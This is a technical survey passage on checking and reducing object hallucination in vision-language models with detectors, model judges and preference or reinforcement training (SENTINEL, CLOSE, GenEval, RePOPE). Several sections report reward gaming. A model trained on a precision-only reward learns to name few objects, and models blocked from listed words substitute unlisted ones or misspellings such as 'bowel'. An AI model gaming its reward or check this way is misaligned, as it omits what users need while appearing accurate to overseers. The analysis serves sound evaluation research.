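Checking every response slows the VLM down each time someone uses it, as when Grounding DINO chooses among five candidates for each sentence. Peng and colleagues therefore moved the checking into training. Their main method, SENTINEL, uses detectors to build preference pairs and trains the VLM on them once. Afterwards, the VLM writes at its normal speed without a detector.

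SENTINEL works on single sentences because hallucinations tend to lead to more hallucinations. In descriptions of 300 COCO photos, invented objects became more common later in the text. When Peng and colleagues removed invented objects from only the second sentence, later sentences also contained fewer.

### From sampled sentences to preference pairs

The training data come from about 4,000 Visual Genome photos, without the human labels. For each photo, SENTINEL goes through these steps:

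1. The VLM writes several candidates for the next sentence, each ending at the first full stop.
2. A parser turns each candidate into triplets such as (cat, sit on, chair). A program keeps the nouns for physical things and drops words for feelings, shapes, quantities and the like.
3. Grounding DINO and YOLO-World each search the photo for every remaining object.
4. An object counts as factual if both detectors find it, as hallucinated if neither does, and as uncertain if only one does.
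5. A candidate with a hallucinated object can be the worse sentence of a pair. A candidate with only factual objects can be the better one.
6. The program stores one sentence of each kind, together with the photo, the prompt and the description so far, called the context.
7. It adds the better sentence to the context and starts again, until the description is finished.

Suppose the description of the street photo so far is "A man sits outside a shop." With invented detector results, four candidates might come out like this:

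| Candidate | Detector results | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Two dogs lie beside the man. | Both find a dog and a man | Better sentence |
| A bicycle leans against the wall. | Neither finds a bicycle | Worse sentence |
| The man has a cup. | Only YOLO-World finds a cup | None |
| A lamp post stands on the pavement. | Both find a lamp post and a pavement | Clean, but unrelated to the context |

The program selects the sentence about the dogs over the one about the lamp post because the sentence about the dogs mentions the man, who is already in the context. This choice has a small effect. The response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 4.3% after training on 8,600 pairs whose better sentence followed on from the context, and 4.6% after training on 14,000 pairs whose better sentence did not.

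A "clean" sentence can still be false. "The man in the red jacket is eating" passes if both detectors find a man and a jacket, so training may favour it even if the colour and action are wrong. Peng and colleagues also describe no special treatment of negation, so a true sentence such as "There are no cars in the street" would probably count as hallucinated because neither detector finds a car.

### The loss

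Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the VLM by minimising this quantity, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)] )

x is the image and the prompt, y₁ is the better output, and y₂ is the worse one. π(y | x) is the probability of output y under the VLM being trained, and π₀(y | x) is its probability under the frozen copy. σ is the logistic function, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to a change in the probabilities.

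Before training, the VLM and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. If training makes the better output 1.5 times as likely as before and the worse output half as likely, the first ratio is three times the second. With β = 0.1, the expression inside σ is 0.1 × log 3 = 0.11, and the loss falls to 0.640.

The loss would also be 0.640 if the better output became half as likely and the worse one a sixth as likely, since the first ratio would again be three times the second. DPO therefore widens the gap between the two outputs without guaranteeing that the VLM becomes more likely to write the better one.

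The context-aware form, C-DPO, adds the context c to the input:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y₁ | x, c) / π₀(y₁ | x, c)] − β log [π(y₂ | x, c) / π₀(y₂ | x, c)] )

Now y₁ and y₂ are single sentences that could each come next. The loss doesn't score the context, and including it would change nothing. The log-probability of a context followed by a sentence is the log-probability of the context plus that of the sentence given the context. The context's log-probability is the same for both sentences, so it cancels in the subtraction.

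C-DPO is thus ordinary DPO with a longer prompt, but it compares two candidates for the same sentence, which share all the text before them. Peng and colleagues also trained on 8,600 pairs of complete descriptions, in which one description had as few hallucinations as possible and the other had as many as possible. The response-level hallucination rate was 10.1% with these pairs, compared with 4.3% with C-DPO.

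### Results

Peng and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B for one pass through 8,600 pairs. Lower is better for the two Object HalBench rates and AMBER's share of descriptions.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, response-level rate | 52.7 | 4.3 |
| Object HalBench, mention-level rate | 28.0 | 2.6 |
| AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | 35.5 | 14.6 |
| AMBER questions on existence (F1) | 82.4 | 88.7 |
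| AMBER questions on attributes (F1) | 64.0 | 67.6 |
| AMBER questions on relations (F1) | 67.7 | 70.6 |
| VQAv2, general questions about images | 78.5 | 78.4 |
| MM-Vet, mixed open-ended tasks | 31.0 | 32.6 |

The response-level hallucination rate fell by 92% on Object HalBench, but the comparable rate on AMBER fell by only 59%. AMBER uses a longer list of object types, so it counts hallucinations that the COCO list leaves out. Scores improved most on questions about existence, as one would expect from training on detections, and slightly on questions about attributes and relations. Scores on the general tests hardly changed.

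The method also worked on newer VLMs, with pairs sampled from each one. On Object HalBench, the hallucination rate fell from 15.0% to 4.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 14.3% to 4.8% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Across seven VLMs, the starting rates ranged from 13.7% to 52.7% and the final rates from 2.3% to 5.0%. The remaining few percent may reflect errors in the detectors, the benchmark, or both. Woodpecker's corrections also brought different VLMs to similar scores.

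None of these figures measures whether the VLM now leaves out more of what is in the photo. AMBER has a measure of coverage, but Peng and colleagues don't report it. They had GPT-4o-mini rate how detailed the descriptions were, and the average rose from 8.21 to 8.32 out of 10, but the rating prompt asked about the text alone. In one of their examples, though, LLaVA-1.5-13B originally described two chairs under a beach umbrella, where GPT-4V described one, and after training it described the umbrella but no chair.

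### Two detectors, and objects they disagree on

Peng and colleagues repeated the training with different detectors:

| Detectors | Response-level rate | Mention-level rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO and YOLO-World | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| YOLO-World | 12.3 | 6.9 |
| Grounding DINO | 14.3 | 7.7 |
| OmDet | 19.3 | 9.9 |

OmDet, another open-vocabulary detector, did worst, and Peng and colleagues observed that it often reported objects that were not there. Combining the other two detectors gave half the rate of the better one alone.

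The first row uses the same two detectors as the main experiment, which reached 4.3%. Peng and colleagues give no reason for the difference. A smaller training set in this comparison would explain it, because the rate depends heavily on the number of pairs. In another of their tests, it fell from 39.0% after 2,000 pairs to 4.3% after 8,600. They don't state how many pairs the detector comparison used, so the 6.6% is best compared with the other rows of its own table.

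Using a second detector also changes what happens to doubtful objects. A single detector has to label every object one way or the other, but two detectors can disagree, and SENTINEL then leaves the object out. That turns out to matter a great deal:

| Treatment of uncertain objects | Response-level rate | Mention-level rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Count them as hallucinated | 8.3 | 5.0 |
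| Count them as factual | 10.3 | 6.9 |

Counting uncertain objects as factual did the most harm. Peng and colleagues suspect that this let hallucinations into the context, which is supposed to contain none. Counting uncertain objects as hallucinated puts true sentences on the rejected side of some preference pairs.

An example with invented figures shows why discarding helps. A VLM mentions 1,000 objects, of which 300 are hallucinated. Each detector misses 15% of real objects and returns a box for 10% of absent ones, and their errors are independent.

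| Label | One detector | Two detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 375 objects, 72% of them correctly | 259 objects, 94% of them correctly |
| Factual | 625 objects, 95% of them correctly | 509 objects, 99% of them correctly |
| Discarded | 0 | 232 |

Real detectors make some of the same errors, so the gain would be smaller. Even so, a cautious verifier is better suited to collecting training pairs than to correcting descriptions. A program that collects pairs can discard a quarter of the objects and sample more sentences, whereas one that corrects a description has to decide what to do with every doubtful object in it.

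Discarding cases where the two detectors disagree doesn't remove the errors they share. If both tend to miss small or distant objects, they will keep causing sentences that correctly mention a bird on a roof to be labeled as the worse of a pair. The VLM may then learn to stop mentioning small objects.

### Verdicts from detectors, VLMs and people

RLAIF-V, a method from 2024, also trains LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO but takes its verdicts from open VLMs. As Peng and colleagues describe it, RLAIF-V splits each response into parts, scores each part and combines the scores into one for the whole. Its hallucination rate was 7.8% at the response level and 4.2% at the mention level, compared with 4.3% and 2.6% for SENTINEL. On AMBER the two were almost level, with hallucinations in 15.7% of RLAIF-V's descriptions and 14.6% of SENTINEL's. RLAIF-V reduced the model's general ability more than SENTINEL did,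 lowering its VQAv2 score from 78.5 to 75.2.

It would be wrong to conclude that detectors give better verdicts than VLMs. RLAIF-V pairs whole responses, and it trains in four rounds with four passes through the data in each, while SENTINEL pairs sentences and makes a single pass. Peng and colleagues' other tests show how much such choices matter. The detectors are the same in every row of this table:

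| Version of SENTINEL | Response-level rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 rewrites both sentences of each pair in another style | 4.8 |
| The context is the VLM's usual output, errors included | 8.6 |
| Pairs of complete descriptions | 10.1 |
| The context is deliberately hallucinated | 14.3 |

Changing only the form of the pairs raised the rate by 5.8 points, more than the 3.5-point gap between SENTINEL and RLAIF-V. When the pairs used complete descriptions, as in RLAIF-V, training on the detectors' verdicts gave a worse result than RLAIF-V. A fair test would have detectors and a VLM label the same candidate sentences, then train a model on each set of labels in exactly the same way.

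Human verdicts reduce hallucination more per example than detectors' verdicts do. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, training on RLHF-V's roughly 1,400 human-corrected responses lowered the response-level hallucination rate to 12.2%. SENTINEL, which uses detectors' verdicts, reached only 39.0% with 2,000 pairs and needed far more data to do better than RLHF-V. However, producing another thousand pairs for SENTINEL requires only some computing time and no annotators.

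Training can also combine pairs from different sources. HA-DPO, which uses GPT to find and rewrite errors, had a response-level rate of 37.0% by itself. Adding 6,000 SENTINEL pairs to its training data lowered the rate to 8.0%.

### Questions about things that are not there

SENTINEL's pairs come from descriptions, but a question can also lead a VLM to invent an object. Asked "Is there a car?", a VLM may correctly answer no, yet when asked "What is the brand of the car?" about the same photo it may name one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Antidote*, used a detector to build training data for such questions, on artificial images:

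1. A language model reads a caption, such as one about a speedboat on a lake. It lists the objects in the scene and others that often occur in similar scenes, such as a bridge.
2. An image generator draws the scene, with an instruction to leave out the second group.
3. Grounding DINO checks both lists. The program removes any object from the first list that the detector doesn't find, and any object from the second list that it does find.
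4. The language model writes questions, including some that take an absent object for granted.
5. The VLM answers each question twice, once normally and once after the prompt has told it which objects are present or absent. The second answer becomes the better output of a DPO pair and the first the worse one.

The detector is needed to check the images because image generators don't reliably follow instructions. If the generator draws a bridge that the prompt excluded and Grounding DINO misses it, the pair will train the VLM to answer that there is no bridge when one is visible.

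Wu and colleagues report that VLMs of the LLaVA family gained over 50% on their own test of questions with a false premise, 1.8% to 3.3% on POPE, and 30% to 50% on two measures of hallucination in descriptions. In early experiments, training only on false-premise questions made the VLM too cautious, so they had to add questions with true premises. A VLM that learns only from its false statements can improve by saying less, and this problem is more serious in reinforcement learning.

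### Rewards that favour saying less

Let S be the number of objects in a description that the verifier supports, and U the number that it doesn't. A simple reward is:

reward = S − wU

The weight w sets how much one unsupported object costs. Two other candidates are the share of mentions that are supported, S / (S + U), and F1, which also takes account of the objects that the description leaves out. In this invented example, a photo contains ten objects and the verifier makes no mistakes:

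| | Long description | Short description |
|---|---|---|
| Real objects named | 8 | 2 |
| False objects named | 2 | 0 |
| S − U | 6 | 2 |
| S − 5U | −2 | 2 |
| Share supported | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The long description ranks higher with w = 1, but the short one ranks higher with w = 5 or with the share alone, even though it omits eight of the ten objects.

The weight w determines how sure the VLM has to be before an object is worth naming. If the verifier will support the object with probability p, naming it changes the expected reward by p − w(1 − p). This is positive only if p exceeds w / (1 + w), which is 50% for w = 1, 83% for w = 5 and 90% for w = 9.

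A heavy penalty does more harm when the detector misses real objects. If it misses 15% of them, p is at most 85% on average, even for objects that are certainly in the photo. With w = 9, naming such an object lowers the expected reward, so a VLM that maximised this reward would describe only objects that the detector reliably finds.

F1 has the opposite weakness. It equals 2S divided by the sum of the number of objects named and the number in the photo, so naming one more object raises the expected F1 whenever p is more than half the current F1. For a description that scores 0.80, that threshold is 40%, so F1 can reward a VLM for naming a bicycle that is probably absent.

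### Measured exploitation of a reward

Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested two of these rewards on InstructBLIP, a VLM from 2023, in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*. In the main experiments, a program compared the objects in each description with the COCO photo's human labels rather than a detector's output, so the rewards were about as accurate as those labels allow.

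They trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The VLM itself stayed frozen, and training mainly adjusted 20 vectors placed in front of the instruction. Since the reward arrives only when the description is complete, Nguyen and colleagues also subtracted a penalty at every token:

adjusted reward = reward − λ KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, a VLM could learn to write bare lists of objects instead of descriptions, because the reward doesn't depend on grammar.

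| Reward | Precision | Recall | CHAIR instance rate | CHAIR response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original VLM) | 72.9 | 71.3 | 27.1 | 60.9 |
| Share of objects that are correct | 93.7 | 20.6 | 6.3 | 14.4 |
| F1 | 93.2 | 70.2 | 6.8 | 17.8 |

Rewarding only precision, the share of named objects that were correct, cut recall from 71.3% to 20.6% because the VLM learned to name few objects, even with the KL penalty. With F1 as the reward, recall barely changed and precision was nearly as high as with the precision-only reward.

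The VLM that exploited its reward has the lowest hallucination rates in the table, so anyone who looked only at CHAIR would choose it over the VLM that still describes the photo. Results such as SENTINEL's are therefore hard to judge without a coverage figure.

With the F1 reward, the average description shrank from 110 tokens to 81. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to fewer redundant and invented details. Recall stayed steady, which supports their explanation for the 80 COCO object types. But the descriptions may also have lost other correct details that earned no reward, such as colours, actions and objects outside those 80 types.

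### When a detector supplies the reward

In a side experiment, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the human labels with a detector's boxes that scored above 0.7. The response-level CHAIR rate fell from 59.1% to 25.5% with YOLOv8x and to 22.3% with the newer YOLOv11x, compared with 17.8% with human labels. The instance-level rate was 7.8% with either detector and 6.8% with human labels.

The detectors provided most of the benefit, but conditions were favourable because both had been trained on COCO's 80 object types, the same types that CHAIR counts. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a more accurate detector gives a better result, but the gap between 25.5% and 22.3% could be chance, since the detectors differ by less than one point of average precision and each model comes from a single training run. They report no recall for the detector-trained versions, so it's unknown whether coverage was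 maintained as well as it was with human labels.

There is reason to expect some loss. Suppose a photo contains ten objects and the detector finds the eight easiest. A description that correctly names all ten has a precision of 0.8 against the detector's list and an F1 of 0.89, while a description that names only those eight scores 1 on both. The reward then measures how well the VLM predicts the detector's output rather than how well it describes the photo.

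Reinforcement learning is more likely to find such gaps than SENTINEL's form of DPO. SENTINEL collects its preference pairs before training, so each detector error affects only the pairs in which it occurs. In reinforcement learning, the VLM keeps writing new descriptions, and those that score well become more frequent, even when the score comes from a detector error.

Training an image generator on such rewards reverses the check, because the prompt is fixed and the image changes until the tool's output supports the prompt. For "a street with two dogs", a program could give a reward of 1 if a detector returned exactly two boxes for "dog". For a sign that should read "BAKERY", the reward could be the normalised similarity between that word and the OCR output. An image with "BAKEPY" would then receive partial credit of 0.83, which training could increase.

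A generator could raise these rewards by following prompts more accurately, or by drawing whatever the tool recognises most easily. When asked for two dogs, it might always draw them large and far apart, and it might write every sign in plain capitals. Such images satisfy the prompt but look increasingly alike. The generator might also learn to draw shapes that the detector classifies as dogs but a person wouldn't. *Antidote* avoids these risks because it uses Grounding DINO only to filter images and doesn't train the generator on the results.

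### Objects outside the list

Any automatic reward depends on which words the program treats as objects. Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, show what can happen to the rest. CLOSE uses neither a detector nor extra training of the VLM. It has the VLM check itself while it writes:

1. When a description first names an object on a list, the program pauses it and asks the same VLM, for example, "Is there a bowl in this image?" The question leaves out the description so far.
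2. The program ranks the object by the VLM's probability of "yes", combined with a second score from a small model that reads the VLM's internal vectors.
3. It refuses a fixed share of the objects, the ones that rank as riskiest.
4. For a refused object, it deletes the text back to the word or further, bans the word and lets the VLM continue.
5. A table of related word forms catches attempts to write the object in another way. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 responded to the ban on "bowl" by writing "bowel".

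The approach works because VLMs recognise many of their own errors when asked directly. The ones that Wang and Lai tested denied 44% to 62% of the objects they had hallucinated. The refused share determines how much true text is lost along the way, as these counts for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 COCO photos show:

| Share refused | Hallucinated objects | Real objects | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 431 | 1,232 | 82.9 |
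| 20% | 183 | 1,198 | 84.8 |
| 30% | 92 | 1,103 | 82.0 |
| 40% | 35 | 970 | 76.8 |
| 50% | 19 | 826 | 69.6 |

Refusing 20% removed more than half of the hallucinations and hardly any real objects. At 50%, a third of the real objects were gone.

These counts cover only COCO's object types. To see what happened to other objects, Wang and Lai had Qwen3-VL-8B describe 500 AMBER photos with 35% of checked objects refused. Two separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 then judged every noun against the photo, with no indication of which version the noun came from. A noun counted as hallucinated or real only if both runs agreed.

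| Objects checked | Hallucinated, on AMBER's list | Hallucinated, not on the list | All hallucinated | Real objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 159 | 153 | 312 | 5,750 |
| AMBER's list only | 0 | 210 | 210 | 4,940 |
| AMBER's list and 21,451 other nouns | 2 | 7 | 9 | 4,346 |

Checking only for the hallucinations on AMBER's list removed all of them, but unlisted hallucinations rose from 153 to 210. When the VLM couldn't use one false word, it sometimes wrote another that wasn't on the list. A benchmark using the same list would have found no hallucinations.

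With the wider vocabulary, total hallucinations fell from 312 to 9, but the descriptions also lost 24% of their real objects. Much of that loss comes from the fixed quota. Only about 5% of the objects in the original descriptions were hallucinated, so a rule that rejects 35% has to reject many real ones. In a smaller test on 100 photos with the wider vocabulary, a 20% quota cut hallucinations from 85 to 18 and real objects by 10%. F1 was still lower than for the original descriptions (82.1 compared with 85.3).

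CLOSE bans words during generation, so its results don't prove that training would shift hallucinations in the same way. But a reward based on 80 object types creates a similar incentive. If the types include bicycles but not lamp posts, the reward doesn't penalize an invented lamp post, and a model can raise its score by replacing an invented bicycle with one. SENTINEL is less prone to this problem because its detectors can search for any noun that the parser extracts.

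Word lists also produce false positives. CHAIR's standard script counted 440 hallucinated objects in Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions of 500 COCO photos. Wang and Lai found that 127 of them were not claims about the object. In 80 cases the script had counted the colour orange as the fruit, and in most of the others it had counted verb forms such as "seated" and "tied" as a seat and a tie. Claude Opus 5.5 then checked the remaining 313 against the photos twice, and judged the object absent both times in only 58 cases. In many of the others, the word had a different meaning, such as "vessel" in "vessel sink", which the script counts as a boat.

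Claude's judgements may contain errors, but it judged none of the 35 real objects that Wang and Lai mixed in as a control to be absent in both runs. A reward that used the same script and labels would therefore penalize Qwen3-VL-8B mostly for correct statements. The VLM could raise its score by calling an orange cat "ginger", without becoming more accurate.

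## Vision tools compared with model judges

The main argument for checking a VLM with a detector instead of another VLM is about independence:

1. A model judge may make the same mistakes as the VLM it checks.
2. A detector learns from different data, for a different task.
3. Its errors are therefore more independent of the VLM's errors.
4. The more independent two systems' errors are, the more their agreement is worth.
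5. So a detector's support for a claim is worth more than a judge's.

The first premise clearly holds when a VLM judges its own output. The VLMs tested in *CLOSE* denied the existence of only 44% to 62% of the objects they had hallucinated, so a self-check would have missed roughly half.

### How different the training is

The second premise is only partly true. Many detectors and VLMs learn from the same photos, especially those in COCO and Visual Genome. Some also share components. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's image encoder, and released versions of OWL-ViT build on CLIP's image and text encoders. If CLIP gives a litter bin a vector close to a bicycle's, both systems start with that error. Grounding DINO has less in common with LLaVA because it uses BERT, an older language model, as its text encoder.

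Automatic labels also link vision tools to the models they are used to check. A VLM trained with SENTINEL has learned from labels produced by Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, so neither detector is an independent check on it afterwards. Similarly, the small judge that Yang and colleagues trained for OmniHallu was rewarded partly for agreeing with the larger system's experts, which include a detector. Removing that reward lowered macro-F1 from 78.94 to 71.55, whereas removing the reward for matching human labels lowered it only to 74.21.

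The third premise also depends on what caused the error. A VLM may add a chair to a description because it has just written "table". A detector doesn't receive the description, so the word "table" can't cause it to make the same mistake. A judge that receives only the claim avoids this mistake too. If the VLM went wrong because an object is tiny, dark or half hidden, the detector may well fail too, since it works from the same pixels.

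### What shared errors cost

Let p₁ and p₂ be two verifiers' error rates, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always err together. The chance that both are wrong about a claim is:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two verifiers each err on 10% of claims, the probability that both are wrong about the same claim is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. They are both wrong about 1% of claims if their errors are independent, and 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5.

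| Correlation | Both wrong | Verifiers agree | Agreed verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 82.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 85.6% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 91.0% | 6.0% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 96.4% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% | 10.0% |

Correlated verifiers agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence. With a correlation of 0.5, the second verifier is wrong on 55% of the claims that the first gets wrong.

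A less accurate verifier can therefore be the more useful second opinion. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first verifier errs on 10% of claims. A detector errs on 15%, and its errors have a correlation of 0.1 with the first verifier's. A model judge errs on 8%, with a correlation of 0.6. When the detector agrees with the first verifier, both are wrong 3.2% of the time, compared with 6.1% for the judge. But the detector disagrees with the first verifier on 20% of claims, while the judge disagrees on only 7%, and somebody has to settle those cases.

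Whether real detectors have such an advantage depends on how their errors correlate with the VLM's, which none of the comparisons below measures. Measuring this would require human-checked claims and the detector's error rates on those the VLM got right and those it got wrong.

### GenEval and its detector

UNIHD did somewhat better than the same VLM without tools in tests by Chen and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, but a VLM still gave the final verdict. The best evidence on tools without a VLM judge comes from image generation, where the claims to check are in the prompt.

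Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, used templates to write 553 prompts, such as "a photo of three dogs". Mask2Former, a segmentation model trained on COCO, finds the objects in each generated image, and a program applies these rules:

| Claim | Rule |
|---|---|
| Object | At least one detection scores above 0.3 |
| Count, from two to four | The right number of detections score above 0.9 |
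| Colour | CLIP prefers the requested colour to the other basic colours |
| Position | The box centres differ in the right direction by more than a minimum distance |

The program crops the image to the object and turns the background grey before checking the object's colour. An image passes only if it matches everything in the prompt.

Ghosh and colleagues tuned some of these settings against human judgements, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For counts, raising the threshold to 0.9 increased kappa from 0.37 to 0.65. For prompts with two objects of different colours, cropping and masking raised kappa from 0.01 to 0.49, compared with 0.65 between people.

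On 1,200 images, GenEval agreed with annotators 83% of the time, close to the 88% agreement between annotators. CLIPScore, which compares the whole image with the whole prompt, reached 80%. GenEval's advantage was greatest on counts, at 22 points, but CLIPScore was slightly better on single objects and colours.

### Whether the scores drifted

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, argue that GenEval's detector has not kept up with newer image generators. They collected 23,226 human annotations, three per image, for images from eight generators. For the original prompts, the table gives the percentage of images that people accepted and the GenEval score. The last column is a hypothetical score, calculated by assuming that GenEval always fails 20% of correct images and passes 20% of wrong ones.

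| Generator | People | GenEval | With fixed 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 45.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 54.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | 65.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 77.0 | 69.6 | 66.2 |
| Flux.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | 63.9 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | 72.6 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 75.9 |

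GenEval scored the oldest generator slightly higher than people did and Gemini 17.7 points lower. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. But the last column shows a gap of almost the same size with no change in the detector's error rates. False passes offset false failures when most images are wrong, but when nearly all are right, there are few wrong images left to pass, so false failures pull the score down. The growing gap therefore does not prove that the detector does worse on newer images. In Ghosh and colleagues' own data, IF-XL, the best generator they tested, already scored 11 points lower with GenEval (61) than with people (72).

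Other evidence for drift is better. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, the detector recognised a dining table generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a score of 0.91, but labelled one generated by Bagel a bench. They point out that COCO usually shows dining tables from above, surrounded by chairs or people. GenEval's errors also vary between generators. People accepted nearly the same share of images from Qwen-Image and Gemini, but their GenEval scores differed by six points. GenEval also ranked Bagel above Gemini, while people ranked Gemini higher. Since papers often report gains of two or three points on GenEval, errors of this size can decide which model appears better.

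A smaller audit in *EPIC* (2026), which introduces a method for controlling image generators, points to the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 reviewed the 227 images that had failed GenEval's check and judged that 190 of them satisfied their prompts. The audit included only failures, so it could not find images that GenEval had wrongly passed, and GPT-5.5's verdicts are not human labels. Researchers still use GenEval's original detector, as in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026).

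GenEval 2 replaces the detector with a VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B. Each of its 800 prompts contains three to ten "atoms", which are objects, attributes, counts or relations. The scoring method, Soft-TIFA, asks the VLM one question per atom and records the probability pᵢ that it gives to the right answer. For a prompt with n atoms, the score is the geometric mean:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

As in SSAV, one low value lowers the whole score. Soft-TIFA separated correct images from incorrect ones with a ROC-AUC of 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for the same VLM judging the whole prompt in one question and 91.2% for GPT-4o doing the same. The comparison covers only VLM-based methods, so it is stronger evidence for asking separate questions than for replacing the detector.

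VLM judges can drift too. Kamath and colleagues tested three successive Qwen models as judges of whole prompts. Each model's judgments matched human judgments well on generators older than itself and less well on newer ones. Asking about one atom of the prompt at a time reduced the decline. Soft-TIFA's scores mostly preserve the human ranking of generators, but they are not estimates of how many images are correct. Gemini got 31.0% of prompts fully right according to people, but its average Soft-TIFA score was 44.6%, a gap not much smaller than GenEval's.

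### Benchmarks that share a detector's labels

A verifier can also score well by repeating the mistakes in a benchmark's labels. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel the 500 COCO photos in POPE:

| POPE's answer | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No, random negatives | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No, popular negatives | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No, adversarial negatives | 2.2% | 7.3% |

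The wrong "yes" labels include a scooter labelled as a motorcycle, and a mouse and keyboard labelled as a laptop. The wrong "no" labels mostly come from objects that are easy to miss, such as people behind glass. Ambiguous cases include whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

Correcting the labels changed the ranking of the 17 VLMs by average F1. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth, while InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The 26B model had answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions and the 78B model to 44%, so the faulty labels had favoured the model that answered "yes" more often.

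As VLMs improve, label errors make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026), which presents a method for deciding when a VLM should look more closely at part of an image, examined 234 single-look answers that POPE's labels marked wrong. Under RePOPE's labels, 137 of these were correct, 41 were excluded as ambiguous, and 56 were real errors.

A detector trained on COCO may have learned the same habits as its annotators. Across POPE's "yes" and "no" questions together, about 5.5% of the labels are wrong. Leaving out the ambiguous cases, a perfect verifier would score about 94%, while one that reproduced every labelling mistake would score 100%. This could inflate several of the gains reported for detectors:

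- **Rewards from YOLO detectors.** This is the clearest case, because CHAIR scored the VLM with the same kind of labels that the detectors had learned from. The fall in the response-level rate from 59.1% to 25.5% may partly reflect shared conventions.
- **SENTINEL.** Shared labels may partly explain why its hallucination rate fell much further on Object HalBench than on AMBER, although AMBER's longer list of objects could explain that too.
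- **Woodpecker on POPE.** Some released versions of Grounding DINO include COCO in their training data. Even so, label errors on one question in eighteen cannot explain MiniGPT-4's rise of 30 points.

The same label errors can make a good verifier look worse. People confirmed only 76.9% of POPE's "yes" labels, so a verifier that accepted those and rejected every wrong or ambiguous one would have a recall of 76.9% against those labels. Woodpecker's recall settled at 77% to 79% for all four VLMs. Its test used only 50 images, and Grounding DINO does miss real objects, but some of the missing recall may be due to POPE's labels rather than the detector.

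### A pipeline built on judges

Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, use VLMs to check preference pairs before training LLaVA-1.5-7B. They start with 8,386 existing pairs, each with a hallucinated response, a corrected version, and notes on the type and severity of each error. The pipeline has four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini each see the image and the pair, and return "approved" or "not approved" with a one-sentence reason.
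2. The program keeps the pair if either judge approves it.
3. If both reject it, LLaVA rewrites the corrected version, using the judges' reasons.
4. GPT-4.1 mini checks the rewritten pair, and the program keeps it if approved.

The judges have to decide whether the correction removes the marked error, keeps the essential correct content and adds no important new error. A detector's boxes could help with invented objects, but they cannot show whether an umbrella is red or whether a correction has removed the main point of the answer. The severity notes also distinguish small local errors from those that change the main meaning of the scene, which a detection score does not do.

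The results are much less clear than the rubric. The first two percentage columns are hallucination rates, so lower is better. Coverage is the share of real objects that the descriptions mention.

| Training pairs | Number | Object HalBench, responses | AMBER, descriptions | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 53.0% | 35.9% | 51.7% |
| Original pairs, no judging | 8,386 | 37.7% | 25.2% | 49.9% |
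| Judged, no examples in the prompt | 8,062 | 36.0% | 25.5% | 49.6% |
| Judged, two examples in the prompt | 7,874 | 40.3% | 26.9% | 50.4% |

Training on the original pairs gave almost all of the benefit. Adding judging without examples improved results by less than two points on Object HalBench and made them slightly worse on AMBER. Each result comes from a single training run, so these differences could be due to chance. The judged versions also used a different loss, which requires a wider gap between the two responses when the error is more severe. This probably made little difference, because with these settings even the worst error increases the initial gradient by only about 2.5%.

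The rule for combining the judges also gives up most of the benefit of having two, because it accepts a pair if either judge approves. If each judge wrongly approves 10% of bad pairs and their errors are independent, this rule lets through 19% of bad pairs, while requiring both to approve would let through 1%. Alqahtani and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can keep disputed pairs, and they report no human audit of the judges' decisions.

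### Cost, speed and repeatability

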